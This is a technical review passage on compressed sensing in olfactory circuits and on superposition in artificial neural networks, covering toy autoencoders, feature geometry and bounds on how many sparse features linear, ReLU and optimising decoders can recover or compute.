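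The more recent *Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding* (2025) supports the idea that broad tuning is useful. Its optimisation for transmitting information produced receptors that generally respond to most odorants, although this property was not built in. But a receptor array can preserve information well even if no neuron recovers the list of odorants. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say they do not assume that the brain uses their algorithm.

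### Whether any circuit decodes the measurements

The networks with lateral inhibition described earlier can find sparse coefficients in principle. *Compressed sensing with stochastic spikes* (Rotermund and Pawelzik, 2011) showed in simulations that a biologically plausible algorithm can come close to the right answer even when neurons communicate by random pulses. In *Neural Circuits for Fast Poisson Compressed Sensing in the Olfactory Bulb*, Zavatone-Veth, Masset and colleagues (2023) set a harder requirement that earlier models had not met. A model of smell should fit the anatomy of the olfactory bulb, where the brain first processes odors, and identify odorants within a single sniff.

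The newest model, by He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), infers which odorants are present separately from their concentrations. According to *Simultaneous detection and estimation in olfactory sensing*, the model's parts correspond to the main cell types of the olfactory bulb, and the approach could lead to testable predictions. These models answer the objection that neurons could not do the calculation, but they are not evidence that neurons do it.

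A simpler method may be enough. *What the odor is not* proposes using silent receptors to rule out every odorant they would have detected. Suppose that each of 300 receptor types responds to a random tenth of 10,000 odorants. If an odour has ten components, about 105 receptors stay silent, and an average of only about 0.2 absent odorants are not ruled out. With 20 components, only about 36 receptors stay silent, and about 250 absent odorants are not ruled out. Elimination is fast and easy, but in this example it works only for very sparse odours and ignores noise.

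### Whether later areas need the original signal

An animal has to decide whether to approach a smell, and may not need to identify the molecules in it to do so. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that a linear classifier was poor at learning arbitrary "good" and "bad" labels for odor mixtures from receptor responses, even though the responses contained enough information to identify most of the mixtures. They then simulated Kenyon cells, neurons at a later stage of the fly's olfactory system. Each cell summed inputs from eight randomly chosen channels, and a threshold kept only 15% of the cells active. With 160 such cells, the classifier could learn labels for up to 300 mixtures with less than 10% error.

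The Kenyon cells expand the compressed code into a sparse one, but they do not recover x. No cell represents an odorant or has to compete with others to explain the input. This model also has anatomical support. *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture of the Visual Cortex* (2015) describes evidence that real Kenyon cells combine their inputs in a way consistent with purely random choice. Random compression followed by random expansion is therefore a better-supported account of the fly's olfactory system than compression followed by sparse recovery.

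In mammals, the evidence for a sparse code after the olfactory bulb is disputed. *Complementary codes for odor identity and intensity in olfactory cortex* (2017) reports that small, randomly chosen groups of neurons in the piriform cortex, the main olfactory area of the cortex, were enough to identify odours, and concludes that its results do not support a sparse code there. The results are evidence against a small set of specialised neurons for each odour. But they are compatible with a sparse code spread randomly over many neurons, because random groups are also sufficient in the simulated Kenyon cells, where only 15% are active.

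Some brain areas seem to discard most of the signal. *A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making* (2023) reports recordings from a visual decision task in which a later area represented only the chosen action, while an earlier area carried more information about the input. A few fibres may be enough to connect such areas because little information has to pass between them, whether or not it is sparse. A neuron that needs only one feature can take the dot product φᵢ·h and tolerate some interference, without recovering the other features.

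### Direct evidence

There is still no evidence that a brain circuit performs sparse recovery. *Front-end Weber-Fechner gain control enhances the fidelity of combinatorial odor coding* (2019) calls it unknown whether the fly's olfactory circuit uses compressed sensing, and Fallah and colleagues describe their model as one of the few applications of the theory to a specific neural code. The mouse recordings mentioned earlier, which showed sparse responses in every layer of the visual cortex, do not obviously support the prediction that long-range neurons fire less sparsely, but a proper test would have to identify which of the recorded neurons have long-range axons and compare them with their neighbours.

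Compressed sensing has a second use in neuroscience, as a tool for researchers. Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2012), in *Compressed sensing, sparsity, and dimensionality in neuronal information processing and data analysis*, review both uses, covering how scientists can build models from limited recordings and how brains process activity with many dimensions. *A novel image-based neuronal network model framework for understanding visual multistability* (2026), a recent example of this second use, simulates a visual network and uses compressed sensing to work out which image the network's activity represents. This use is much safer, because the researchers know all the connections in their simulation and do not have to assume that any neuron carries out the recovery.

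## Superposition in artificial networks

Researchers can read every weight in an artificial network, so they can check more easily than in a brain whether a layer compresses a long list of features into a shorter list of activities. Interpretability researchers call this "superposition".

### Overlap and recoverability

Prieto and colleagues define superposition for a set of features whose directions form the columns of Φ in h = Φx. The set has to meet two conditions:

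- Overlap: every feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set.
- Recoverability: a single decoder estimates every feature in the set to a chosen accuracy.

They measure accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. A perfect decoder scores 1, and a decoder that always returns the feature's average scores 0.

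Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, two features in a single unit. The directions are 1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The decoder returns max{h, 0} for the first feature and max{−h, 0} for the second. It is wrong only when both are active, because h is then 0 and it misses both. Each feature's mean squared error is therefore p² and its variance is p(1 − p), which gives

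R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is about 0.95 for p = 0.05 and 0 for p = 0.5, so the same two directions can meet the definition when features are rare but not when they are common. The decoder also matters, since no linear decoder scores above 1/2 here at any p.

The two conditions do not involve the number of features. Two directions 60° apart in a plane meet both, although the plane has room for two orthogonal directions. Elhage and colleagues instead require that ΦᵀΦ, the table of all dot products between directions, have no inverse. This is true whenever there are more features than units. Read literally, it would also count a layer that stores five features orthogonally and gives 15 others no direction. Shi and colleagues therefore add a separate measure, the largest number of features that together meet both conditions, divided by the number of units. A value above 1 means the layer has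 more recoverable features than units. In the one-unit example with rare features, the value is 2.

### Smolensky's definition by addition

The word has an older meaning. Klindt and colleagues quote a 1990 definition by Paul Smolensky, in which a representation Ψ is superpositional if the pattern for several things together is the sum of their separate patterns:

Ψ(A and B) = Ψ(A) + Ψ(B).

The model h = Φx satisfies this for every Φ, even when each feature has its own unit. Klindt and colleagues also require that some directions not be orthogonal, which brings the definition closer to current usage but still does not require the features to be recoverable. The table compares four codes for two on/off features, where a feature is recoverable if some decoder reaches an R² of at least 0.9.

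| Code | Patterns add | Polysemantic units | Directions overlap | Features recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit for each feature | yes | no | no | yes |
| The same code rotated by 45° | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Opposite directions in one unit, p = 0.05 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Opposite directions in one unit, p = 0.5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

All four codes are superpositional in Smolensky's sense, but only the one with opposite directions and p = 0.05 meets both of Prieto and colleagues' conditions. The "superposition catastrophe" that Bowers and colleagues described earlier uses the older meaning, because it concerns patterns whose sum is ambiguous.

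### Polysemantic units and composed codes

As noted earlier, polysemantic units alone do not establish superposition. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats rotated and non-orthogonal directions as two separate causes of polysemantic units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) remarks that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity", but the match is loose. The prefrontal neurons described earlier respond to particular combinations of factors, whereas a polysemantic unit may respond to several unrelated features separately. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that word forms confound measures of superposition. For example, a unit active for both river banks and savings banks may simply detect the word "bank".

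Distributed codes also include codes without superposition. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example with 16 objects, which combine four shapes with four colours. A local code needs 16 units, one for each object. A code with one unit for each shape and each colour needs only eight, and represents a red triangle by activating two of them. This code is distributed with respect to objects, but it has no superposition, because each shape and colour has its own unit and the directions don't overlap. Four binary units are enough if each object is assigned an arbitrary pattern, but this code works only if objects appear one at a time, because different pairs of patterns can have the same sum.

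Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later called these two strategies composition and superposition. A network can use both, for example by storing the eight shapes and colours in five units.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces superposition, using small networks and artificial features that they had specified themselves. The input is a vector x of n feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, with all numbers in that range equally likely. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. The network calculates

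h = Φx and x̂ = ReLU(Φᵀh + b).

The first step compresses the n features into m units. The second takes the dot product of h with each feature direction, adds a bias for each feature and applies a ReLU. This is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and its weights are "tied" because the same matrix Φ both compresses and decodes. Training adjusts Φ and b to minimise the average of

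L = I₁(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x̂ₙ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ determines how much an error in feature i costs.

One experiment used 20 features and five units, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. A model without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The model with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active, but it represented more than five as features became sparser. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs with opposite directions, and in the sparsest runs all the represented features shared dimensions. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results.

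The loss function explains why the ReLU matters. Without it, and with a slightly simpler input distribution, the loss is proportional to

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖φᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(φⱼ·φᵢ)².

The first sum falls when another feature gets a direction of length 1, and the second rises with every overlap. In this linear model, representing more features than there are dimensions never pays. With the ReLU, inputs in which a single feature is active with value 1 contribute

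Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖φᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(φⱼ·φᵢ + bⱼ)².

A negative overlap now causes no error, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive one. Overlap still causes errors when several features are active together, but sparsity makes this rare. With five features and p = 0.2, two or more are active in 26% of inputs, compared with 8% for p = 0.1.

### Dropped, shared and dedicated dimensions

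To isolate the effects of sparsity and importance, Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with two features and one unit. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second feature's importance I from 0.1 to 10. They compared the results with three fixed choices for the two directions: (1, 0) represents only the first feature, (0, 1) represents only the second, and (1, −1) represents both with the same unit.

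The best output for a dropped feature is its average, so the loss from dropping it is its importance times its variance of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing causes an error only when both features are active, and the decoder then misses each by the smaller of the two values. The square of this smaller value averages 1/6, so the loss from sharing is (1 + I)p²/6.

For p = 0.3, the best choice is to drop the second feature if I is below 0.24, to share the unit if I is between 0.24 and about 4.2, and to dedicate the unit to the second feature if I is higher. For p = 0.05, sharing is best when I is between about 0.027 and 37.5. When p is above 4/7, sharing is never the best of the three options.

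The best choice switches abruptly at these boundaries, and the trained networks showed similarly sharp changes, which Elhage and colleagues call phase changes. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, ignoring the biases. He found an optimum that the fixed choices leave out, in which both directions are about 0.71, and one transition in which the weights change smoothly.

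### The pentagon and fractional dimensions

In the best-known example, a network has two dimensions in which to represent five features of different importance. When the features are always active, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the others. At S = 0.8, it stores the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions. At S = 0.9, it stores all five as a pentagon.

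Neighbouring unit-length directions in a pentagon have an overlap of about 0.31, so the decoder needs a negative bias to suppress the interference. Suppose that each direction has a squared length of 1.45 and each bias is −0.45. If a single feature is active with value 1, its own output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, its neighbours' outputs are 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the other two get negative values that the ReLU sets to 0. However, the decoder returns only about 0.28 for a value of 0.5, and 0 for any value below 0.31. Soft thresholding causes the same kind of shrinkage. The trained networks had a smaller negative bias, which left some interference.

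To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖φᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(φ̂ᵢ·φⱼ)²,

where φ̂ᵢ is φᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature orthogonal to all others has dimensionality 1. In a regular pentagon, each feature has 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5, and the five together use exactly two dimensions.

They trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 units at many levels of sparsity, and found that the dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions:

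| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The 30 dimensions often divide into small groups like these at right angles to one another, so a feature interferes only with the others in its group. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is at least partly peculiar to their model, and unequal features distort it even in that model. When one of the five features in a pentagon becomes about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution drops it and arranges the remaining four as two opposite pairs.

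### Correlated features

Features in these experiments were mostly independent, so interference between them was noise. Interference can help when features are correlated. Suppose two features always have the same value and both have the direction 0.71 in a single unit. The dot product of h with either direction is then 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which equals both x₁ and x₂. Half of each estimate comes from the other feature, and even a linear decoder recovers both exactly.

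Prieto and colleagues found a similar effect with real text. They trained autoencoders like the toy model on lists showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages from Wikipedia. With 200 units, words with related meanings had similar directions. These clusters weakened with 800 units but reappeared when they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay favours the clusters because exploiting correlations requires a total squared length of only about one per dimension, whereas suppressing interference requires about one per feature. In another network, the months formed a circle, and the direction for "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas".

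The toy model's geometry keeps overlaps between feature directions small or negative, but in real networks, correlated features may have large positive overlaps. Large overlaps raise the coherence of the dictionary, so the coherence guarantee described earlier weakens or no longer applies, even if a decoder adapted to the correlations works well.

### The compressed-sensing bound

Elhage and colleagues used compressed sensing to limit how many features the toy model can hold. Their proof turns the toy model into a complete recovery method:

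1. Assume that Φ has the restricted isometry property and that the model reconstructs every k-sparse x with a sufficiently small error.
2. Keep the k largest entries of x̂ to identify the active features.
3. Adjust the values of those features until they reproduce h exactly.
4. Apply an existing theorem, which states that a recovery method of this kind needs m to be at least of order k log(n/k).

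On average, pn features are active. Setting k = pn gives

m ≥ C · n · p · log(1/p)

for some constant C. For a fixed p, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of units. Exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions would fit, but adding features also increases the number active at once. With C = 1 and natural logarithms, the limit is about 4.3 features per unit for p = 0.1, 22 for p = 0.01 and 145 for p = 0.001. The theorem does not fix C, so these figures show how the limit grows with sparsity, not how many features a particular layer holds.

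The bound applies only loosely to the trained toy models, as Elhage and colleagues partly acknowledge. Training minimises the average error, while the proof assumes a small error for every k-sparse input. A model that drops a feature also violates the restricted isometry property, because that feature's direction has length zero. The bound can then apply only to the features the model keeps.

### The fourth-moment condition

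The toy model stores features and reads them back, whereas real layers also calculate with them. Scherlis and colleagues studied a small case of such calculation. Their network has to output v₁x₁² + … + vₙxₙ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, but has fewer units than features. Each unit squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds up the results and a constant. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss is

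(κ − 1) Σᵢ(‖φᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(φᵢ·φⱼ)²,

where κ is the fourth moment, the average of xᵢ⁴. It equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution and is higher for distributions with rare, large values. A higher κ makes it more costly to represent a feature badly, while the cost of overlap stays the same.

They show that features share dimensions only if κ is above 3. Suppose two equally important features (v₁ = v₂ = 1) have one unit available. Dedicating the unit to one feature gives a loss of κ − 1. If both use it equally, the best squared length is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), and the loss is 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Sharing gives a lower loss when 4/(κ + 1) is less than 1, which means κ > 3. For κ = 9, the loss is 8 with a dedicated unit and 3.2 with sharing.

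The condition depends on the whole distribution of a feature's values, not just how often the feature is zero. A feature that is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise ±1/√p has κ = 1/p, so sharing requires p < 1/3. Features with a Laplace distribution have κ = 6, so they can share even though they are almost never exactly zero.

For models with many features, Scherlis and colleagues treat dimensionality, which they call capacity, as a limited resource. If κ is above 3, each additional fraction of a dimension given to a feature brings a smaller benefit than the last, so it can be better to divide the dimensions among several features. Let λ be the benefit of a little more capacity at the optimum, in the units of vᵢ. A feature gets no capacity if vᵢ is below 2λ/(κ − 1), a whole dimension if vᵢ is above λ, and a fraction of one in between. At κ = 3 these limits coincide, so no feature gets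 a fraction of a dimension. At κ = 20 the limits are about 0.11λ and λ.

The value 3 depends on the squaring units; in the autoencoder example above, the limit for two equally important features was p = 4/7. Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern with several other activation functions. The two studies are good evidence that features tend to share dimensions when they are rarely active and similar in importance, while a feature that is much more important than the rest gets its own dimension. Neither study gives a threshold that can be applied to a language model.

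### Polysemantic units without a shortage of units

These explanations assume that units are scarce. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show that polysemantic units can also form when there are enough units for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity. Their post *Incidental polysemanticity* describes an autoencoder similar to the toy model, but with a penalty on the sum of the absolute activities in the hidden layer. The penalty makes the units compete to represent each feature. Small random differences at the start of training determine which unit ends up representing it, and the same unit can end up representing two unrelated features.

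Spare units do not prevent this. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 units, about five pairs of features would share a unit, even though about 900 units would be unused. Training may separate some of these pairs. But if two features never occur together and have opposite signs in the same unit, a ReLU decoder recovers both exactly, so separating them would not reduce the reconstruction error.

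Such a pair meets Prieto and colleagues' two conditions for superposition, even though the layer has far more units than features. Polysemantic units are therefore weak evidence that a network has run out of dimensions, even when the directions overlap.

The result depends on the assumption that the features never occur together. In a discussion of the post, Lecomte agreed that the result is probably very sensitive to this assumption, but considered the assumption fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely coincide. The result also depends on the penalty, which was strong enough in these experiments to align the features completely with individual units. Ordinary networks do not necessarily have such a penalty.

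### The argument for interpretability

If a network stores its features in superposition, it may be possible to read them out again. Klindt and colleagues make this argument in three steps. Training makes the relation between features and activations linear, sparse coding recovers the features, and measures of interpretability check the result. To explain a network's behaviour, one also needs the causal claim that Shi and colleagues place near the top of their scale. The full argument has six premises:

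1. Features add linearly, so that h ≈ Φx.
2. Few features are active at once.
3. The directions are suitable for recovery, so that different sparse vectors x produce clearly different activation vectors h.
4. A feasible decoder exists, which can compute x from h and Φ accurately and at reasonable cost.
5. Researchers can learn the directions from activations, without knowing the features in advance.
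6. The network uses what the decoder finds, so that changing a recovered feature changes the network's behaviour by the expected route.

If all six premises hold, researchers can list the features active at any moment and use them to explain what the network does. The compressed-sensing guarantees derive the fourth premise from the first three, but they assume that Φ is known and do not cover how the network uses x.

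Klindt and colleagues support the first premise by citing a theorem about networks that learn to classify. Under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a network with the lowest possible loss represents the underlying variables up to a linear transformation. But the theorem assumes as many dimensions as variables, so it does not cover a layer with more features than units, which is the case the argument depends on. Klindt and colleagues list this as a limitation.

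A network could also compress features without representing them as a sum of directions. Elhage and colleagues give the example of storing two numbers between 0 and 1 in a single activity by rounding the first down to one decimal place and putting the second in the remaining digits. The pair 0.73 and 0.4 becomes 0.74, and a decoder can then recover 0.7 and 0.4. Sparse recovery would fail because the code is not a weighted sum of two fixed directions. Elhage and colleagues think that networks rarely use such codes because they are hard to learn and take extra layers to read.

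The toy model provides evidence mainly for the third and fourth premises. It shows that training can find overlapping directions from which a very simple decoder recovers most of the information. The other premises hold by design, because the researchers made the model linear and the features sparse, could read the directions from the weights, and trained the network to output every feature.

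## What linear, ReLU and optimising decoders can recover

The compressed-sensing bound, with m of order k log(n/k), assumes a decoder that solves a new optimisation problem for every activation vector. The next layer of a network can only take weighted sums, using the same weights for every input, and apply a simple nonlinearity such as a ReLU. An outside observer may therefore recover features that the next layer cannot read in one step, so we cannot infer from the bound alone what a network can use.

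*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that earlier work often treated as one. Linear representation means h = Φx. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a fixed probe, a vector whose dot product with h gives the feature's value to within a chosen error.

### Two features in one unit

The earlier example of two on/off features in one unit, h = x₁ − x₂, shows the difference between the two claims. The ReLU decoder explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or 0.99 for p = 0.01, while the best linear decoder explains exactly half, however rare the features are. Each feature has variance v = p(1 − p), so h has variance 2v and covariance v with x₁. The share explained by the best linear decoder is the squared correlation, v²/(v × 2v) = 1/2.

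The best linear decoder is x̂₁ = p + h/2. For p = 0.01, it returns 0.51 when only the first feature is active, 0.01 when h is 0, and −0.49 when only the second is active. A ReLU can rise for positive h and stay flat for negative h, which a straight line cannot do. The ReLU decoder is better only if p is below 1/3. Shi and colleagues conclude that a linear probe's low score does not show that a feature is absent from a layer.

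A linear decoder that reconstructs n independent features of equal variance from m units can explain at most m/n of their total variance, because its output varies in at most m dimensions. The limit of one half is the case where n = 2m. With 4,096 features and 512 units, the limit is one eighth, and sparsity does not raise it.

Explained variance is a harsh measure for a feature that is almost always zero, so this result may not rule out linear decoders. If a feature is 1 in one input out of 50,000, its variance is about 0.00002. A decoder that is wrong by 0.1 on every input has a mean squared error of 0.01, which is 500 times the variance, but a threshold of 0.5 on its output would separate the active cases from the inactive ones perfectly. Garg and colleagues use the largest error on any feature as their criterion, which suits rare features better.

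### One linear map for every sparse input

Suppose that the values of x lie between −1 and 1 and at most k of them are nonzero. Garg and colleagues ask how many units, m, a layer needs for one set of probes to read every feature to within ε on every such input. They prove that, for fixed ε, m of order k² log n is enough. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, k active features together cause an error of at most ε. Random directions have overlaps this small once m is of order (k/ε)² log n.

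The more important result is that no other arrangement does much better. For a fixed ε, m must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). This is harder to prove, because a probe need not point in the same direction as its feature. For example, let "cat" have the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (0.6, 0.8), with an overlap of 0.6. The probes (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy" recover both values exactly, since each is orthogonal to the other feature's direction. Garg and colleagues even construct codes in which all the feature directions nearly coincide and linear probes still work. Overlap between feature directions therefore proves nothing by itself. What matters is the overlap between each probe and the other features' directions, and the proof shows that this cannot always be small:

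1. List the dot products of all n probes with all n feature directions in an n × n table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the rank of the table is at most m.
2. By a theorem of Alon, a table with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has a high rank. If m is too small, every group of about n/(4k) features therefore contains a pair in which one feature's probe overlaps the other's direction by more than ε/k.
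3. By Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, there must then be so many such pairs that a single probe overlaps 2k other features by more than ε/k.
4. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign. If those k features are active together, the probe's error exceeds ε.

For a million features with 20 active at once, k log(n/k) is about 216 and k² log n is about 5,500, using natural logarithms and leaving out constants. With 40 active, the two figures are about 405 and 22,100. Doubling the number of possible features to two million raises either figure by less than 7%. A linear decoder can thus read a very large number of possible features, but it needs many more dimensions as more of them are active at once.

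Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe does not change this growth. If a ReLU's output is positive exactly when its feature is active, the weighted sum before it must be higher for every input that has the feature than for any input that lacks it, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. A threshold on the weighted sum would then also detect the feature, and Garg and colleagues prove essentially the same lower bound for thresholds, even if features are only on or off. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU greatly improves the average result but still fails on the worst input, in which both features are active.

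### Typical inputs and worst cases

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a ReLU decoder, whose output is ReLU(ΦᵀΦx + b), for features that are either 0 or 1. They count decoding as successful if the output is positive for exactly the active features.

One of their examples has 50 features and 25 units, with directions arranged so that every overlap is either 1/7 or −1/7, the smallest size possible. If three features are active, the dot product of h with a feature's direction is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7 for an active feature and at most 3/7 for an inactive one, so any threshold between these values works. If four are active, both bounds are 4/7, and no threshold works for every combination. In general, for more than m + 1 directions with overlaps of equal size, the decoder handles every combination only if the number of active features is at most about half of √(m(n − 1)/(n − m)), which is close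 to √m/2 when n is much larger than m. For random Gaussian directions, the limit is between order √(m/log n) and order √m.

Most combinations of active features are much easier to decode than the worst ones. In the same example, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show a set of six active features that the decoder identifies correctly with a threshold of 6/7. Their theorem for random patterns assumes that each feature is active independently with the same probability. If the directions cover the space evenly and have low coherence, and the expected number of active features is well below m/log n, the decoder finds the right set with high probability.

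The constants in this theorem matter for layers of realistic size. Suppose there are a million features, the success probability is 99%, and the directions are as evenly spread as the Welch bound allows, if such an arrangement exists. With 100,000 units, the theorem covers about 600 active features on average, while the worst-case limit is 167. With 10,000 units, it covers 49 on average and the worst-case limit is 50, so the theorem for random patterns is no improvement on the guarantee for every pattern.

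Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, reaches a similar conclusion for a linear decoder followed by a threshold, starting from random directions and one fixed set of active features. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√m. If k such overlaps all had the same sign, they would add up to k/√m, and keeping this below a fixed error takes m of order k². Random signs mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about √(k/m), and m only has to grow in proportion to k. Keeping the error small for all n features at once adds a factor of log n. Vompa's formula without noise is

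m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure.

For a million features, 20 of them active at value 1, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, Vompa's formula gives about 3,100 units. The construction by Garg and colleagues, which works for every set of 20 active features, needs about 90,000 for the same ε. The phase-transition formula gives about 320 units for basis pursuit. For typical sets, an optimising decoder therefore needs roughly a tenth as many units in this example, partly because Vompa's formula is a cautious guarantee. The table compares how the requirements grow.

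| Decoder | Sets of active features covered | Growth of m | Value for n = 1,000,000 and k = 20, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | all | k log(n/k) | 216 |
| One linear map, with or without a ReLU | all | between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n | 1,440 to 5,500 |
| One linear map and a threshold, random directions | most | k log n | 276 |

The saving is much larger if some active features are weak. A threshold can detect a feature only if its value is more than twice the possible error. If the strongest active features have the value 1 and the weakest 0.1, ε has to be 0.05 instead of 0.5, and Vompa's formula then requires 100 times as many units, about 306,000. Without noise, basis pursuit recovers both strong and weak features. With noise, the linear decoder needs even more units, because interference and noise together must stay below ε.

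The cancellation also depends on the directions being unrelated to which features occur together. Interference between related features, such as "December" and "Christmas", can help the decoder when they occur together. Vompa points out that reasoning about an unusual combination, such as Christmas in July, may require recovering the features without this help. A guarantee for most random sets does not cover such cases if the network's directions reflect the usual combinations.

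### Decoding over several layers

A network with several layers can apply more than a single linear map and ReLU. In each round, one standard sparse coding algorithm corrects its estimate of x using the part of h that the estimate does not yet explain, then applies a soft threshold. Each round resembles one layer, and later rounds remove interference that the first could not. According to Vompa, transformers can provably carry out algorithms of this type. A deep network could therefore, in principle, use features that are packed too densely for its next layer, or the one-step encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder, to recover.

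Trained networks may not do this, and a layer may not need to recover many features anyway. Garg and colleagues note that if the next layer has m units, it has only m probes, far too few to read a million features individually. They take this as a sign that layers do more than extract features one by one.

### Computing new features

Most layers have to compute new features from old ones, which takes more units than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that compute ANDs of pairs of features, where an AND is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Storing n′ sparse on/off features takes on the order of log n′ units if the number active at once is fixed, but computing n′ chosen ANDs needs on the order of √(n′ log n′) units.

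The lower bound comes from counting. There are n′! ways to assign n′ different ANDs to n′ outputs. If one architecture can perform every assignment with suitable weights, those weights must contain at least log₂(n′!) bits, which is roughly n′ log₂ n′. A fixed number of m × m weight matrices with fixed precision holds only on the order of m² bits, so m must be at least of order √(n′ log n′). For a million ANDs, this expression is about 3,700, whereas log n′ is about 14. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes the ANDs without error using on the order of √n′ log n′ units, if at most two inputs are active. The network is considerably larger when more inputs can be active.

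Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a family. A particular function can need fewer units. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a single layer computes the ANDs of all pairs of n features. Each ReLU neuron sums a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it is active only if at least two of them are. To read "A and B", one averages the outputs of the neurons that receive both.

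Suppose that each neuron receives a random tenth of the features, and the readout averages the neurons that receive both A and B. If only A and B are active, the average is 1. If only A is active, it is 0. If A and a third feature C are active, a tenth of these neurons also receive C, so the average is 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 still gives the right answer. But if A is active together with ten features other than B, the average is 1, and the readout wrongly detects "A and B". The method therefore depends on sparsity, and each neuron must receive a smaller fraction of the features when more of them are active.

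Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed to compute the AND of every pair of n input features grows only as a power of log n if each feature has its own unit, and roughly as √n if the inputs are themselves in superposition. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's bound, because the list of all pairs is fixed and the weights need not specify which ANDs to compute. The result is far from a practical estimate. When each feature has its own unit, the power is 8, and Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ n is about 25 billion for a million features. That is still only a twentieth of the number of pairs.

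Suitable random layers also make all these ANDs readable without any training. So a probe that finds "A and B" in a trained network does not show that the network learned to compute it, let alone that later layers use it.

### Fifty neurons and one hundred functions

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported that a trained network with 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 functions. Bhagat and colleagues then traced its advantage to a linear mixture of the inputs, which the design had added to the target as a side effect.

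Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed this mixture in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). Their network has 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons, and 100 outputs. Each output should equal the ReLU of the corresponding input. Each input is zero with probability 0.98 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, so on average two inputs are active.

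When the network was trained to minimise the squared error, it computed 50 of the functions almost perfectly and did not compute the other 50. When it was trained to minimise the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also led to sharing.

A higher exponent gives large errors more weight relative to small ones. Ignoring a function causes a large error on one output, while sharing neurons causes small errors on many. For example, one error of 0.5 contributes 0.25 to the squared error, and 30 errors of 0.1 contribute 0.30, so ignoring the function gives the lower total. With fourth powers, the contributions are 0.0625 and 0.003, so sharing gives a much lower total.

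The network trained on fourth powers represents each input by a pattern of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the patterns of 10 to 12 inputs. An active positive input therefore drives about a tenth of the neurons, so this is a sparse distributed code. To test whether the pattern identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activities produced by one input onto the neurons of another input's pattern. For every pair with patterns of equal size, the largest output was then that of the second input.

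Three numbers describe most of the remaining structure: one weight for neurons in the pattern, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the decoder. A network built from the trained patterns and these three numbers had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for a network that computes only half the functions. The trained network's outputs are systematically too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, because shrinking them also reduces the interference on inactive outputs.

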